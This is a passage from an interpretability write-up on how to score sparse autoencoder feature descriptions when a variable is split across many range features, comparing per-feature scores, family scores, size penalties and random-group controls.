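GPT-4o then read up to five descriptions from one cluster, followed by five new descriptions, one from the same cluster and four drawn at random from other clusters. It picked the one from the same cluster 66% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing.

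The judge sees only descriptions, so the test measures whether they resemble one another, not whether they fit the activations. Ten copies of "text with line breaks" would be easy to match, as would ten exact ranges of character counts. Finer splitting could make the test easier, because it would fill the cluster with nearly identical descriptions. Taking the wrong options from a related family, such as one for line width, would make the test harder.

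Each example cluster in the paper has a theme, such as the key objects in a sentence, but no particular order. Even if a cluster followed a continuous variable, the judge could recognise all its members without knowing their order.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, merge features that have similar descriptions, a method they call Meta-Autointerp. They used it to study how a language model's play in the board game Diplomacy changed during training. They ran game records through a public SAE with 262,000 features and had a language model rate how interesting each candidate feature was. They removed features rated below 3 out of 5, then had a language model merge the remaining features that fired in similar contexts into "meta-features". One meta-feature, for a Napoleonic persona, combines four features, including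 one for royal titles.

To test a description, three language models each compared a passage from early in training with one from late in training and decided which came first, both with and without the description. The description significantly improved their accuracy for 26 of 29 meta-features (90%) and for 9 of 20 single features (45%). Some of this gap may come from the filter for interesting features rather than the merging.

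The results were less consistent when people did the same task. One SAE-based description raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, while another lowered it by 28. Yan and colleagues point out that some of the sampled passages contained no instance of the behaviour described.

Meta-Autointerp measures whether a merged description helps with a particular comparison. Training progress is a graded quantity, but the meta-features don't divide it into ranges, and the judges only had to distinguish the first five rounds of training from the last five. The method wasn't designed to recover a continuous variable, and the results give no evidence that it did.

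Averaging activations across a family could also hide a variable's value. Yan and colleagues plot a meta-feature's strength as the average of its members' activations, which works well for features that rise together. In a family of range features, one member weakens as the next strengthens, so the average would stay roughly level across the variable's whole range and indicate only that the variable was present.

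### Family scores can be inflated too

Replacing per-feature scores with family scores would not remove the incentive to split, because a family's score also rises as its features split. In the earlier example with on/off features, the explained variance for n ranges is 1 − 1/n², which rises from 0.99 for ten ranges to 0.9999 for a hundred. The increase is much larger when measured in bits, from 3.3 to 6.6.

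The effect is visible in Dalili and Mahdavi's test. When they allowed 24 features instead of six, the accuracy of the BatchTopK SAE rose from 68.9% to 86.7%. Their own SAE reached 94.8% with 24 directions across four blocks. With 24 features, the BatchTopK SAE was only about as accurate as one six-direction block of their SAE. A comparison that ignored the number of features would have missed this difference.

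The model's precision limits how far splitting can raise the score. Suppose all character counts from 0 to 150 are equally common and the model's estimate has a typical error of five characters. The highest possible R² is then about 0.987, and splitting the counts into ranges much narrower than five characters would add almost nothing to the score. Reporting the family's score next to a probe's can show how close the family is to that limit.

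We can also test the predictor on values left out when fitting it. Suppose a variable takes the whole numbers from 0 to 99 equally often, and we leave out 2, 7, 12 and so on up to 97. For each range feature, the predictor learns the average of the remaining values in that feature's range.

| Number of ranges | R² on new passages, if it has seen every value | R² on the unseen values |
|---|---|---|
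| 10 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| 50 | 0.9997 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0 |

With 100 features, each value we leave out has its own feature, which never fired while we fitted the predictor, so the best guess is the overall average. But 50 features still do better than ten, because leaving out single values only penalises a family that works as a lookup table, with one feature per value. To penalise features that cover broader ranges, we would have to leave out longer stretches of values. Leaving out ten consecutive values would penalise a feature that covers only five of them, so the length of the stretch determines how narrow a feature's range can be before the score penalises it.

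A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty for size, for example by scoring the family as R² − γn. With γ = 0.001, a family of ten gets 0.980 and a family of a hundred gets 0.900. The score peaks at about 13 ranges, or at about 27 if γ is ten times smaller. The number of ranges in the best family therefore depends largely on γ, and anyone using this score has to justify the value they choose.

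Description length, which Fel and colleagues used to compare block sizes, replaces γ with a count of bits. If the split features cover equal, separate ranges, the extra bits needed to name the active feature exactly equal the bits saved in describing the value. The longer list of features adds further bits, so splitting would increase the total description length.

Taken literally, this would favour a single feature for the whole variable, even if that feature gave no information about the variable's value. The researcher would first have to set a minimum precision and could then look for the shortest description that achieves it.

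Restricted R² in effect limits family size if n is the same for every dictionary. With ten features allowed, the circle split into ten arcs scores 0.97, while the circle split into 40 arcs scores about 0.25. This removes the incentive to split, but it goes further than many researchers would want, because even an orderly family of 40 features gets a low score.

Any penalty also depends on which features count as members. In their artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues count a feature as part of a shape's support if it fires on at least 10% of the shape's points. If a variable is split into 40 separate ranges of equal size, each feature fires on 2.5% of the points. None would count, so this highly fragmented family would appear to have no members and would receive no penalty.

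*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) adjusts for SAE size when comparing image models. An SAE with more features has more chances to match a biological signature, so the researchers cluster each model's decoder directions into the same number of groups. They use each group's share of the total activation as its strength.

The same step would stop a wide language-model dictionary from scoring higher only because it has more features to choose from. But a group's total share loses the variable's value, as the average in Meta-Autointerp does. A researcher would therefore have to fix the number of groups and keep the separate activations inside each one.

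### Random groups as a control

A family score means little unless it beats the score of a random group of the same size. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, controlled for this by replacing its groups of related features with random ones 500 times and recalculating its statistics. The two main statistics reached p = 0.002, the lowest value that 500 draws allow. A third, at p = 0.108, was within the range that random groups produced, so without the control it would have looked like evidence about families.

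*HiPACE* matches its random groups to the real ones in size, but not jointly in other properties, such as how common the tokens are. This could matter a lot for range features, because most features in a large dictionary would never fire on a set of prompts about years. A random group would therefore predict nothing, and almost any family would beat it. A fairer control would choose only from features that fire on the test prompts about as often as the family's members do.

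The baseline for a family's score should also repeat the search that found the family. If 32,768 features were independent noise, the strongest would still have a correlation of about 0.3 with the year across 199 prompts, as many as Bhalla and colleagues used. A researcher who keeps the ten best features and compares them with ten random ones would find a difference even if no feature represented the year. Shuffling the years among the prompts and repeating the whole search would show how much of the score comes from the selection. The researcher could instead choose the features on one set of prompts and score them on another.

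### Whether to replace per-feature scores

The main argument for replacing per-feature scores is that a family score concerns what the model represents. If the model represents the year as a position on a curve, a researcher wants to know how well the dictionary shows that position. Ten scores for ten decades, however high, don't measure this. A family score also counts the variable once, so splitting can't raise the average by adding high-scoring features.

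Bhalla and colleagues argue that analysis tools should treat groups of features as "coherent units". They suggest that changing a single feature often steers a model badly because it pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it. A variable's features agreed better between SAEs as a group than individually, so a family score may also depend less on the particular SAE and more on the model.

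But a family can only be scored after its features have been grouped, and Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution". A low family score could mean that the dictionary represents the variable badly, or that the grouping method missed the features at the ends of the range. Two teams could also get different scores for the same dictionary because they grouped its features differently. Per-feature scores are noisy, but they avoid this problem because everyone agrees on what a feature is.

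Families built from known values also cover only the variables a researcher thought of. To grade a whole dictionary this way, we would need a list of the variables the language model represents, and no such list exists. Bhalla and colleagues studied nine chosen variables, and an average over those nine is weak evidence about the rest of a dictionary with 32,768 features.

Many features may have no family. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, only 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family whose description predicted its activity well (an F1 and a correlation of at least 0.8). Replacing per-feature scores with family scores would leave the other features without a score. Each of these could be treated as a family of one, but then most family scores would just be per-feature scores.

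Researchers also label, look up and steer with single features. If the feature for 40 to 50 were labeled "40 to 60", the label would mislead anyone who used that feature. The prediction of the value, restricted R² and the order of interventions don't depend on labels, so all three could be perfect for a family in which every label was wrong.

This last objection seems decisive. Three of the four family scores measure the dictionary, not its descriptions, so they can't replace a test of descriptions. The fourth tests only the description of the whole family. A family score also adds little for discrete concepts such as base64.

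### Reporting both, with families weighted once

A dictionary's average can count each variable once without discarding the per-feature scores. The researcher first averages the scores sᵢ within each family g and then averages over the F families, counting any feature without a family as a family of one:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{family}} = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{g} \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{i \in g} s_i$$

In the earlier example, 50 range features that scored 0.95 raised a dictionary's average to 0.800, and counting them as one feature lowered it to 0.751. The grouping doesn't have to be perfect. If the method split those 50 features into five groups of ten and counted each group once, the average would be 0.756, still far below 0.800.

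The opposite mistake, merging unrelated features, would be harder to notice. If 50 such features each deserved a high score, they would count as one, and the average would be too low. Researchers should therefore report the ordinary average next to the weighted one, with the number and sizes of the families. A large gap between the averages would show that the grouping affects the result and needs checking.

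Weighting each feature's score by its share of the total activation would avoid the need to group features. Zhang and Wang argue that features with a larger share should count for more. If one feature splits into several that cover separate ranges, and each keeps the original activation within its range, their shares add up to the original feature's share. Splitting would then raise the weighted average only if the scores improved.

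Weighting by share could let a few very active features dominate the result. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fired most often contributed a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and over 30% in some SAEs. A character count, which has a value at every token, could get far more weight than a rare concept that matters more to the person using the dictionary. Weighting by share also can't correct a score that rises because the test has become easier.

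For a known continuous variable, a researcher could report the average per-feature score with neighbouring negatives, how accurately the family predicts unseen values, how accurately the probe predicts the same values, and the number of features in the family. If the per-feature scores were high but the family predicted the value poorly, some ranges might be missing, or the researcher might have grouped the wrong features. If the family predicted the value well but its members scored poorly, the researcher would fix the descriptions first. The character count in Haiku could easily be such a case, where better descriptions would help but a new dictionary probably would not. Ten features are enough to locate the count, but the passages where each one fires did not make their roles clear.
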